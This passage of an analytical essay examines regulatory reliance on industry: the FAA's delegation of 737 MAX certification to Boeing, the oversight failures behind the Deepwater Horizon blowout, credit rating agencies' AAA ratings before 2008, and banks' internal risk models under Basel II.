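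The House committee went further and called the FAA's failures the result of regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on two other safety issues, the rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. These cases come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than a general complaint that the FAA and Boeing were too close, because they show specific decisions shifting towards what Boeing wanted. They don't explain how MCAS was approved, though, because the specialists who might have objected didn't know enough about it to do so.

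An FAA survey of its safety staff in 2019 and 2020 gives some support to the wider charge. Of those who responded, 43 per cent thought the agency delegated too much, and 49 per cent did not believe it would address safety concerns. But only a quarter of the staff took part, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The same survey found that 71 per cent believed their immediate manager supported safety.

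### The defence of delegation

The *Official Report of the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process* (2020) was much less critical. The Transportation Secretary had set up the committee, a panel of aviation and safety experts, in April 2019. Its report defended delegation and said the FAA's certification system contributed effectively to the world's safest aviation system. The committee did not try to assign blame, and it believed that its collaborative approach had helped people to speak freely. That approach also made it less likely to find anything that the FAA or Boeing preferred not to volunteer.

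The panel noted that the fatality rate for air carriers had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, a remarkable improvement that any critic of delegation has to account for. But the 2019 figure plainly excludes the two MAX crashes, which fell within that US fiscal year. With about a billion passengers a year, their 346 deaths alone would have made the rate about 35 per 100 million. The crashes involved Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, but the FAA had certified the aircraft's design. Airline safety in the United States also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, so the fatality rate is only indirect evidence of how well the FAA judges designs.

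The FAA approved the MAX by amending the certificate it first issued for the 737 in 1967, which allowed it to concentrate on what had changed. Critics suspected that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer. The special committee had a stronger case against this criticism. It asked a wide range of people in industry and government, who consistently disagreed with the critics. They were probably right about MCAS, which was new and would have been covered by the review either way.

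Their answer is less convincing for the cockpit's warning system. The FAA had granted Boeing an exception from modern rules on crew alerts, partly because of the cost of meeting them. The MAX therefore lacked a system that helps pilots prioritize several warnings at once, which every other Boeing airliner family had. A new certificate might have made that exception harder to get. The panel itself recommended looking more closely at how a changed part interacts with the rest of an aircraft and how changes add up over time.

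It also gave a more sympathetic account of the growth in delegation. The FAA had initially kept 58 of the project's 93 certification plans and delegated the other 35, then delegated more as it became more confident in the design and in Boeing. This is a sensible use of scarce engineers if the confidence comes from something other than the company's own documents.

### What changed afterwards

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA even if the agency hasn't asked for it, and gives the FAA a say in who serves in an ODA unit. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how people will respond before it can delegate findings on a critical design feature. If that rule had applied in 2016, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second figure for MCAS.

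The act also set up an expert panel on ODA companies' safety culture, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the unit's members or retaliate against them. Some opportunities remained, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

By then attention had turned from Boeing's designs to its factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, after mechanics at a Boeing plant had failed to secure it properly. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. That October the inspector general published *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), an audit that lawmakers had requested before the blowout. The inspector general concluded that the FAA's own audits were "not comprehensive enough" to identify important discrepancies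 on the production line, according to Reuters' *US watchdog criticizes FAA oversight of Boeing production*.

The FAA had already taken back Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that individual aircraft are safe to fly when they leave the factory. The certification of MCAS, by contrast, concerned the design of every MAX. Boeing lost the power to issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but it kept its ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*.

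On 29 September 2025 the FAA began returning this power to Boeing, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The following July, the FAA (2026) reported that eight months of data showed comparable findings whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and it restored Boeing's full authority for both models from the 20th. Production was also rising, and Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the monthly production limit had reached 47.

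Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's was a better test than trusting Boeing's record, because it let the FAA compare the two groups directly. However, the comparison can't reveal defects that both groups missed. Boeing's inspectors also knew they were being compared, and may have been more careful than they will be in future. The FAA could learn more by planting harmless defects on a few aircraft and counting how many each group finds.

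The FAA has kept more of the certification work for itself. When it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026, it stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' responses (FAA, 2026). It had also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. Certification took almost a decade, some of which Boeing spent fixing technical problems such as an engine anti-ice system that could overheat the surrounding structure.

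In November 2026, the inspector general opened another audit, of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. The office had last audited the oversight of suppliers in 2008, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). In a 2024 report, the office found that FAA inspectors did not ensure that suppliers carried out a basic check that they could make a part to the approved design.

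## What the Deepwater Horizon inquiries found about offshore drilling oversight

The FAA delegated safety checks to Boeing's employees, but in offshore drilling the US government left some of the most dangerous decisions to oil companies without asking anyone to check them. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig above it. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days.

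President Obama appointed the Oil Spill Commission to investigate the causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Its *Final Report* (2011) blamed mistakes by BP; Transocean, which owned the rig; and Halliburton, which supplied the well's cement. It also severely criticized the regulator. The commission had only six months and no power to compel testimony, and it finished before engineers had fully examined the rig's main safety device, so later inquiries are a useful check on its findings.

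### A regulator that also collected royalties

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said the conflict between these roles "consistently led to revenue trumping safety as a priority", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

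According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, MMS had about 1,600 employees, but only about 55 of them inspected the 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that the number of staff who worked on permits and inspections fell by 36 per cent between 1983 and 2010, while offshore oil production rose by 185 per cent between 1982 and 2007. Much of the new drilling was in deep water, where it is harder to control a well.

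The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) criticised how MMS distributed its inspectors. The Pacific region had one inspector for every five facilities, compared with one for every 54 in the Gulf. But the Pacific had only about two dozen platforms, so moving all its inspectors to the Gulf would have added about five people there.

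The agency also struggled to hire people who could challenge an oil company's engineers. Even after its successor got permission to pay more in 2015, a new petroleum engineer started on about $40,000, roughly half what the industry offered. In September 2010, the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* found that almost half of the inspectors surveyed thought they had not had enough training. Some relied on company representatives to explain the technology they were inspecting.

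### Industry standards in federal rules

MMS took many of its technical requirements from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association. An agency can make a private standard binding by "incorporating it by reference", which means that a regulation names a particular edition of the standard and companies must follow it as if its text were part of the law. In a reply to the commission, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (2011), API counted more than 235 of its standards for exploration and production and said government regulations referred to 80 of them. MMS had a good reason to use them, since a 1995 law requires federal agencies to adopt private standards where practical.

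However, API also lobbies for the oil industry. Companies can ignore a demanding standard while it is voluntary, but once it becomes law, they all have to pay to meet it. API's members therefore had a reason to keep its standards easy to meet. One representative told the Oil Spill Commission that the standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator" instead of the industry's best practice. This is one person's description of a large collection of documents, and it doesn't show that any particular standard was too weak. If API did set a standard too low, though, MMS was likely to write it into law.

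API could also offer a standard in place of a rule. In 1991, MMS proposed that every offshore operator have a plan for managing safety. API wrote a voluntary version, Recommended Practice 75, and MMS let companies decide whether to follow it. In 2006, MMS asked for comments on a compulsory rule. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, most respondents praised API's document but said that a third party should judge companies' plans, because MMS, which had been poorly staffed for years, might lack the resources and expertise.

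The government finally made the practices in API's document compulsory in October 2010, six months after the blowout. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council welcomed this as a first step. The Chemical Safety Board was less satisfied, because the rule did not require companies to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable.

Norway's offshore regulator also relies heavily on industry standards and works closely with oil companies, but it audits the companies with its own staff and specialists from an independent research organisation. Companies cannot drill without its consent. MMS also had to approve drilling, but it had far less expertise to judge when it should refuse.

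### The test that no rule described

Drilling crews control a well partly with heavy mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas below. At Macondo, the crew was preparing to leave the well so that BP could return later to produce oil from it. To do this, they had to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, after which the cement at the bottom would have to hold back the oil and gas.

The crew checked the cement with a negative-pressure test. They lowered the pressure inside the well, closed the well and watched the pressure. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays low and nothing flows, so a rise in pressure probably means something is leaking in.

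The pressure in the drill pipe climbed repeatedly, to as much as 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew attributed this to a supposed effect of the heavy mud and accepted a second reading that showed no flow. They continued removing the mud, and the rig exploded less than two hours later.

The Oil Spill Commission found that federal rules did not require this test or say how to carry it out. The industry had no standard procedure for it, and neither did BP or Transocean. When a regulator bases its rules on an industry's standards, its rules have the same gaps as those standards.

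MMS had approved BP's plan for this stage of the work four days earlier, within about 90 minutes of receiving it. Nobody at the agency had to see the test results. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council thought a compulsory review might have exposed the leak before work continued. That is plausible, because a reading of 1,400 pounds per square inch was a clear warning. But the reviewer would have needed to know what a good result looked like and be willing to stop an expensive rig.

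The commission itself needed help from the industry. *Lessons Learned*, a part of its report, describes how Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. To test the cement independently, the commission turned to Chevron, an oil company. Chevron had the right equipment and had not been involved in the accident, but it would presumably have preferred a finding that blamed particular companies to one that blamed deepwater drilling in general.

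### Trust in the blowout preventer

If a crew loses control of a well, its last defence is the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well at the seabed. Some valves close around the drill pipe. As a last resort, a blind shear ram drives two steel blades through the pipe and seals the well. At Macondo, the pipe had buckled to one side, and forensic investigators later concluded that the blades could not cut it cleanly.

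MMS had received warnings about these blades in studies it had paid for. In 2004, a consultant reported that the device might not work in deep water, where the surrounding pressure makes cutting harder. MMS required no changes, according to the Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010). The agency had, however, responded to an earlier warning with a 2003 rule requiring companies to show that their blades could cut the pipe they were using. The MMS engineer who approved BP's drilling permit testified in May 2010 that he had not looked for this proof and that nobody had ever told him to.

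Dependence on the industry for information explains this failure less well than it explains the missing test, because MMS had its own evidence and did not use it. Acting on the studies might still not have been enough, since they mainly examined blade strength, and at Macondo the pipe was also in the wrong place.

### Relying on BP to stop the leak

The government had no equipment of its own for closing a well a mile underwater, so it had to supervise BP's attempts. Two MMS employees separately told the Oil Spill Commission that senior Interior officials had asked them what they would do if the government took over. Both said they had answered that they would hire BP or another major oil company.

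Officials also needed to know how fast the oil was flowing. BP had a strong reason to prefer a low figure, because the law allowed fines of up to $4,300 a barrel for a spill caused by gross negligence. At that rate, a flow of 60,000 barrels a day would add about $237 million more in fines each day than a flow of 5,000.

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 1,000 | Apparently BP, without supporting documents |
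| 28 April | 5,000 | A government scientist's rough estimate |
| 27 May | 12,000–19,000 | A government-led group of scientists |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | Government scientists with better video and pressure readings |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings after BP capped the well |

The government produced the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day itself, so the error can't simply be blamed on BP. Its method was poor, yet the figure remained official for a month. BP released a short video of the leak on 12 May. An outside engineer needed that footage to make his own estimate, but he interpreted it without BP's help, and within days he put the flow at about 70,000 barrels a day. His estimate was somewhat too high but far closer than the government's.

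The low estimate probably made it harder to stop the leak. In late May, BP tried to force the oil back down by pumping heavy mud into the top of the well. Evidence in later court cases showed that BP engineers had not expected this to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. The official estimate was still 5,000 when pumping began, and the attempt failed. The Oil Spill Commission concluded that the underestimates had hampered planning. In 2012, BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by withholding information about the flow.

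The August estimate implied that about 4.9 million barrels had left the well, some of which BP captured. In 2015, a federal judge put the total at 4 million, of which 3.19 million had reached the Gulf. This fell between the figures argued by the government and BP, whose experts still disagreed despite having much better data.

By July, the government had brought in scientists from its national laboratories and the US Geological Survey. When BP closed a new cap on the well on 15 July, the pressure rose less than they had hoped, which meant oil might be escaping through the surrounding rock. If so, keeping the cap closed could make the leak much worse. Paul Hsieh of the Geological Survey worked overnight on a model of the reservoir and found that the well could be intact, with the pressure low because the reservoir had already lost so much oil. The government let BP keep the cap closed, and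 it held. Hsieh relied on pressure readings from BP's equipment, but he had the expertise to interpret them independently.

### Money, conflicts of interest and expertise

Underfunding explains only part of MMS's weakness. It accounts for the shortage of inspectors and some of the poor training, and it left the agency more dependent on what companies told it. But MMS had enough money to commission studies of blowout preventers, and asking companies for the proof that the 2003 rule already required would have cost very little.

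The conflict over revenue explains why MMS might have hesitated to slow down drilling. It explains the missing test rule less well, because reviewing one test would have delayed a well by hours and hardly affected royalties. The Denver Post also described MMS employees who accepted gifts, and sometimes sex and drugs, from oil companies. That corruption doesn't explain why the industry's own standards lacked a procedure for the test.

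Industry resistance comes closest to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. MMS proposed a specific safety rule in 1991, the industry offered a voluntary substitute, and almost 20 years passed before the rule became compulsory. It is less clear whether an earlier rule would have prevented the blowout, since a company can have a safety plan and still misread a test. Besides faulting MMS, the Oil Spill Commission held industry, members of Congress and several administrations responsible for resisting or failing to support stronger oversight and the funding for it.

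Carrigan puts more weight on a long shift in public and political opinion towards producing more oil. On that view, MMS was largely doing what elected officials wanted, and reorganising it would not change much unless their priorities changed too.

These explanations overlap, but the regulator's reliance on industry expertise best explains why the rules left out the test, since the industry had not written down how to do it either. More inspectors would still have had no test requirement to enforce. For the blowout preventer, the bigger problem was that MMS did not act on what it knew.

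### The split and the merger

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS on 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking. A separate office took over royalty collection that October. On 1 October 2011, according to GAO, the department divided the remaining work between two bureaus, one for leasing and environmental reviews and the other for safety. The commission's chairs had wanted more distance between the two bureaus. ENR reported that they objected to an earlier stage of the plan, in which every division still answered to the same senior official.

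The number of inspectors in the Gulf rose from 55 in April 2010 to 92 five years later, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The new safety bureau had more trouble finding engineers, whose number rose only from 106 in October 2011 to 129 in April 2015.

The split lasted less than 15 years. On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order reuniting the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Leading Democrats had already asked for an investigation of the plan, which they said could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The merger combines leasing and safety again but leaves the royalty office separate, so it only partly restores the old conflict of interest.

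The new agency has moved quickly on both leasing and regulation. In July it advanced a sale of seabed leases for critical minerals (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). In August it proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Oil and Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). Later that month, Patteson (2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*) reported that the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was about to join Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well.

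## What documents and deal data show about credit ratings before 2008

Financial regulators wrote credit ratings into their rules, much as MMS did with an oil association's standards. Credit ratings are private companies' opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay a debt. Before 2008, a US bank's required capital depended partly on the ratings of its investments, and some pension funds could not buy anything rated below "investment grade", the range from AAA down to BBB. The issuer, the firm selling the debt, usually paid for the rating.

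Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the credit rating business. They gave AAA ratings to thousands of securities made from subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. By February 2010, 93 per cent of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 had fallen below investment grade, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the record of a hearing on the agencies by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the subcommittee later concluded that the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 were perhaps the "immediate trigger" of the financial crisis.

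### How risky loans became AAA debt

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from a pool of home loans. The bank that creates it usually divides it into tranches, which are claims on the pool's income ranked by priority. The top tranche gets paid first, and the bottom tranche takes the first losses.

Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and a default wipes out the whole loan. The top tranche has first claim on 80 per cent of the money, so it loses only if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.08 per cent. Griffin and Tang (2009) report in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that Fitch's limit on the chance of default for AAA debt over seven years was roughly the same. A bank could therefore turn four-fifths of a pool of risky loans into AAA debt.

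Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall across the country. Each loan has a 37 per cent chance of default if prices fall and a 7 per cent chance if they don't. Each loan is as risky overall as before, and the correlation between any two loans is only 0.09. But the top tranche now has about a 10 per cent chance of a loss, more than 100 times higher than before. A small change in the assumed correlation can therefore greatly change the tranche's estimated risk.

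A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) can repeat the process. A bank might collect one of the lower tranches from each of 100 mortgage pools and divide their income into new tranches, some of them AAA. Suppose each lower tranche covers the losses from the 16th to the 20th default in its pool. If the pools are independent, very few of these tranches will fail together. But if house prices fall everywhere, about 37 loans default in every pool and nearly all the lower tranches become worthless. The CDO's AAA tranche is then worth almost nothing, although nearly two-thirds of the homeowners are still paying.

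CDOs built from other securities had little protection against a fall in the housing market. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examined 534 of them. On average, about 70 per cent of their assets were housing securities and another 19 per cent were tranches of other CDOs, which also depended heavily on housing.

### Who borrowed what

Regulators used the agencies' ratings but had little means of checking them. Federal law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, from evaluating the agencies' models. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005, testified that no regulator had set standards for measuring how good the ratings were.

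The agencies, in turn, relied on data from issuers. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) describes how an issuer sent S&P a file with at least 85 pieces of information about each loan. S&P's model checked whether the entries met its criteria, but nobody at S&P checked whether they were true. The issuer had to promise that they were accurate and buy back any loan with incorrect data. S&P discouraged its staff from even using the term "due diligence" because it feared legal liability. It also had no records of how individual loans had performed, so it used its customers' data to build its 1996 model and later bought data from vendors.

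Arturo Cifuentes, who rated CDOs at Moody's in the late 1990s, testified to the subcommittee that his team had always checked what bankers told them. He thought an agency that didn't check should at least have warned investors.

Griffin and Tang explain that banks designing CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. If a design failed, the bank could change the size of the tranches or the mix of assets and try again.

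For mortgage-backed securities, S&P ran its own model on the issuer's data, so the common claim that the agencies simply used the issuers' models is wrong in that case. The claim is closer to the truth for some CDOs. In *Statement of Richard Michalek* (2010), a former Moody's lawyer recalled that his group at first had no model of its own. Its analysts examined the assumptions in each bank's model, tested the model and confirmed that they could reproduce its results. Moody's later offered a standard model for a limited number of deals. Even when an agency used its own model to estimate defaults, the bank, often using the agency's tools, separately analyzed whether each tranche would receive its payments.

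Moody's CDO analysts also took their colleagues' existing ratings of mortgage securities as given, although Michalek learned in 2000 or 2001 that some might not have been reviewed for more than two years. An error in a mortgage rating therefore carried over into the CDO rating, where it could grow.

### What the Senate investigation found

The subcommittee spent more than a year investigating the agencies and subpoenaed hundreds of thousands of documents, according to its final report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. At the April 2010 hearing, former employees testified that the agencies had delayed corrections that might lose them business.

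Raiter's team had collected data on 2.8 million loans, compared with about 650,000 for the model S&P was using. By early 2004, the new data suggested that the existing model underestimated the risk of some subprime and similar loans. S&P refused to fund a replacement in three successive budgets, although its revenue from mortgage ratings had grown tenfold in a decade. It adjusted the old model in March 2005. That month, an S&P employee wrote that the company could have released the adjusted version months earlier if it hadn't had to "massage" the figures for risky loans "to preserve market share".

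In July 2006, S&P introduced a stricter mortgage model, which required 40 per cent more protection against losses for BBB subprime securities. S&P did not retest securities it had already rated with the new model, nor did Moody's when it tightened its own. Two securities with the same rating could therefore have passed quite different tests.

Michalek said Moody's had become less willing to turn down deals as its share price and its income from complex securities rose. Several banks had asked Moody's not to assign him to their deals, in some cases because he asked too many questions.

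Eric Kolchinsky, who managed the rating of subprime CDOs at Moody's, learned in September 2007 that the company was about to severely downgrade many of the underlying mortgage securities. His group was still rating new CDOs as if the old ratings were correct. He objected, and Moody's announced a procedure for marking the ratings down. The following month, his manager demanded an explanation for a fall in the group's market share from over 98 per cent to 94 per cent. Soon afterwards, Kolchinsky had to move to a smaller, lower-paid job.

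These witnesses had reasons to be critical. Raiter had retired in frustration, and Moody's had eliminated Michalek's position and later suspended Kolchinsky. Emails from the time support much of what they said, but investigators choose which emails to publish. One exhibit showed a Merrill Lynch banker accepting a fee on the understanding that Moody's would seek "middle ground" on the ratings. The day before the hearing, the subcommittee learned of a longer version, in which Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees. Kolchinsky also said that, to his knowledge, senior managers had never explicitly forced anyone to lower standards.

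The documents are good evidence that staff knew about particular problems and that managers cared a great deal about market share, but they cannot be used to estimate reliably how many ratings would have been different without the pressure over market share.

### What the deal data show

Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three agencies, which they do not name, on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They built a simple model whose results had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's, which suggests that the agency's model was fairly conventional. They then compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

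| CDOs | AAA share according to the agency's model | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the lowest model result | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| All 916 | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| Fifth with the highest model result | About 85% | 85.3% |

The agency made the AAA share larger than its model implied in 84 per cent of cases. Across the whole sample, the adjustment added an average of 12.1 percentage points. Agencies say they consider features that a model may miss, such as insurance or an experienced manager, but these explained very little of the difference. The best predictor of a larger adjustment was a poor result from the model, so CDOs of very different quality ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

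The AAA tranches of CDOs with larger adjustments were more likely to be downgraded by July 2009, even after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If analysts had made those adjustments because they noticed real strengths that the data left out, these CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others.

Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had not followed its published standard. Before April 2007, only about 1 per cent of AAA tranches met its limit on the probability of default for AAA debt, and more than 90 per cent met only the AA limit. New CDOs then began to meet the AAA limit, although Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. The looser standard enlarged the average AAA share by only 2.7 percentage points, less than the adjustments did. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standard, the average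 AAA tranche would have been rated BBB.

The agency had its own model, but that doesn't show its judgment was independent, because it set aside the model's result most often when the result was bad for the issuer. The data can't show why. The analysts may have wanted to please a customer, or they may have sincerely believed that a normal CDO should be about three-quarters AAA.

Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for "rating shopping", in which an issuer picks the agency that offers the best rating, using 30,499 securities held by the 534 CDOs. If issuers had been shopping, securities with only one rating should have been downgraded more often. In the raw figures, however, 13 per cent of them had been downgraded by January 2008, compared with 22 per cent of those with three ratings. After allowing for differences in the securities' type and age, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that those with a single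 rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. For AAA securities, the difference was about 14 points in one version of the test but not statistically significant in another.

Shopping of this kind can explain only a small part of the collapse, because just 6 per cent of the securities had a single rating. These data wouldn't show whether issuers also threatened to drop agencies and then kept those that gave in.

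A second rating was less of a safeguard than it seemed. Moody's and S&P gave the same rating to about 70 per cent of the securities that both had rated. Cifuentes found this agreement suspicious, because S&P rated the probability of default while Moody's rated the expected loss. Competition may have pushed their ratings together. The agreement could also reflect a correlated error, if neither agency allowed for house prices falling everywhere at once. Griffin and Tang found no clear benefit from multiple ratings in their sample once they accounted for the year of issue.

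### Payment, gaming and honest error

The evidence that issuers' payments distorted ratings comes mainly from the unexplained adjustments and the emails about market share. But issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings fell much less. In the recession of 2001–02, corporate downgrades averaged 1.8 steps on the rating scale, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz, while downgrades of mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products averaged about five steps in 2007 and 2008. The comparison is rough because the two downturns were very different, but it suggests that payment alone was not enough to cause the collapse.

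Ratings of complex securities were also easier to game, because a bank can redesign a CDO far more easily than a manufacturer can redesign its business. Suppose a model is right on average but misjudges the AAA share of a design by about 3 percentage points in either direction. If a bank tries 20 equally risky designs and submits the one with the largest AAA share, that share will be about 5.6 points too large on average. The bank can do this without lying or knowing where the model is wrong, because the design with the largest AAA share tends to be one the model overrates.

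There is good evidence that banks could tune CDOs to the rating agencies' models, but little evidence of how often they did. Some went further than choosing a favourable design. In August 2007, S&P analysts found that a CDO called Delphinus had passed S&P's model with about 25 placeholder assets, and that the issuer had swapped them for worse ones within a day. Gaming doesn't explain the adjustments that Griffin and Tang found, though, because a bank that had successfully tuned its CDO to the model wouldn't need the agency to depart from the model's result.

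Honest error best explains why so many ratings failed together. The agencies had little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform in a downturn, and their assumptions about correlation were sometimes very optimistic. For CDOs backed by corporate debt, S&P assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. In 2005, Cifuentes and a colleague at the bank Wachovia called this assumption "outdated and implausible".

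By early 2004, S&P's own analysts had evidence that its mortgage model was too lenient, so after that, commercial pressure probably did more than ignorance to keep S&P from correcting it. Raiter believes that using the new model promptly would have made the riskiest deals unprofitable. That is plausible for deals that needed an S&P rating, but some issuers might have gone to an agency with a more lenient model.

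### What the reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to judge risk. Bank regulators replaced ratings with their own formula for the capital that banks must hold against mortgage securities and CDOs. The rules for American insurers and the international standards for bank capital still use ratings.

The act also created an office at the SEC to examine each registered agency every year. The examiners can check whether an agency follows its own procedures, but the SEC is still barred from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Under later SEC rules, an outside firm that checks the loans behind a security must certify its findings, and the agency must publish the certificate with its rating, which makes it easier for investors to see whether anyone checked the data. S&P had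 separately adopted a policy of retesting existing securities within a year of changing a model, which addresses one of Raiter's main complaints.

Issuers still pay for most ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to deals, so issuers could no longer choose their own. The final act only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Making investors pay instead would not entirely remove the conflict of interest, because a fund allowed to buy only highly rated debt also benefits from a generous rating.

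## What loan data show about banks' own risk models

American regulators used to let rating agencies judge how risky a bank's investments were. International rules go further and let large banks judge their own risks. A bank's internal model estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and that estimate helps set how much capital the bank must have. Researchers can later compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults.

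### Why regulators accept banks' models

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put into it, including profits they have left there. If a bank lends out 100, of which 92 came from depositors and 8 from shareholders, it can lose 8 and still repay its depositors in full. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because they keep the profits while deposit insurance and government rescues absorb some of the losses. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

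The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. The rules sorted assets into a few broad classes, and a loan to a company generally required capital of 8 per cent, whether the company was thriving or nearly bankrupt. This was a flaw, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) explain in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, because riskier loans in the same class earned more interest but needed no more capital.

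In 1996 the committee let banks use internal models for trading risk, the risk of losses on the securities and other contracts they trade. Basel II, published in 2004, extended the idea to loans. Safe loans would need less capital and risky ones more, so banks would have less reason to seek out the riskiest borrowers in each class.

Regulators also hoped the new rules would improve how banks managed risk. In Germany, a bank had to use a model in its own business for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it. A bank that relies on a model to make lending decisions has a reason to keep it accurate. The model can also include things an outsider rarely sees, such as the quality of a company's managers.

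### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the loan, the Basel II formula is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R·G(0.999)) / √(1−R)) − PD].

K is the required capital as a share of the loan. PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. R is a correlation that measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. N is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve falls below a given point, and G is its inverse.

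The term beginning with N is the default rate in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse. The formula subtracts PD because a bank should cover its ordinary losses from its income, and multiplies by LGD to turn defaults into losses.

The bank always estimates PD. Under the simpler "foundation" version of the rules, regulators set LGD, at 45 per cent for an ordinary unsecured corporate loan. Under the "advanced" version, the bank estimates LGD too. Regulators set the formula for R in both versions. For large companies, R is almost exactly 0.12 + 0.12e^(−50PD), so it falls from 0.24 for the safest borrowers towards 0.12 for the riskiest.

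If a company has a 1 per cent chance of default, R is 0.193, G(0.01) is −2.33 and G(0.999) is 3.09. The fraction inside the brackets is −1.08, and N(−1.08) is 14.0 per cent. Subtracting the 1 per cent chance of default leaves 13.0 per cent. The capital requirement is 45 per cent of that, or 5.9 per cent of the loan. If the bank reports a 0.5 per cent chance of default instead, the requirement falls to 4.2 per cent. On €1 billion of such loans, the bank would need about €42 million of capital instead of €59 million, although the borrowers are as risky as before.

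| Reported probability of default | Default rate in the one-in-1,000 year | Required capital, as a share of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| 3% | 22.5% | 8.8% |

Small changes in the estimated probability of default affect required capital most for the safest borrowers. Cutting the estimate from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent reduces required capital by nearly as much as cutting it from 3 to 1 per cent.

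### German loans under two sets of rules

Basel II took effect in Germany in 2007. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 chose internal models, and they held about half of the loans. These banks divided their lending into portfolios, such as loans to medium-sized companies, and the supervisor approved the models for one portfolio after another, typically over five years. In the meantime the banks reported default probabilities for all loans, but only the estimates in approved portfolios affected their capital requirements.

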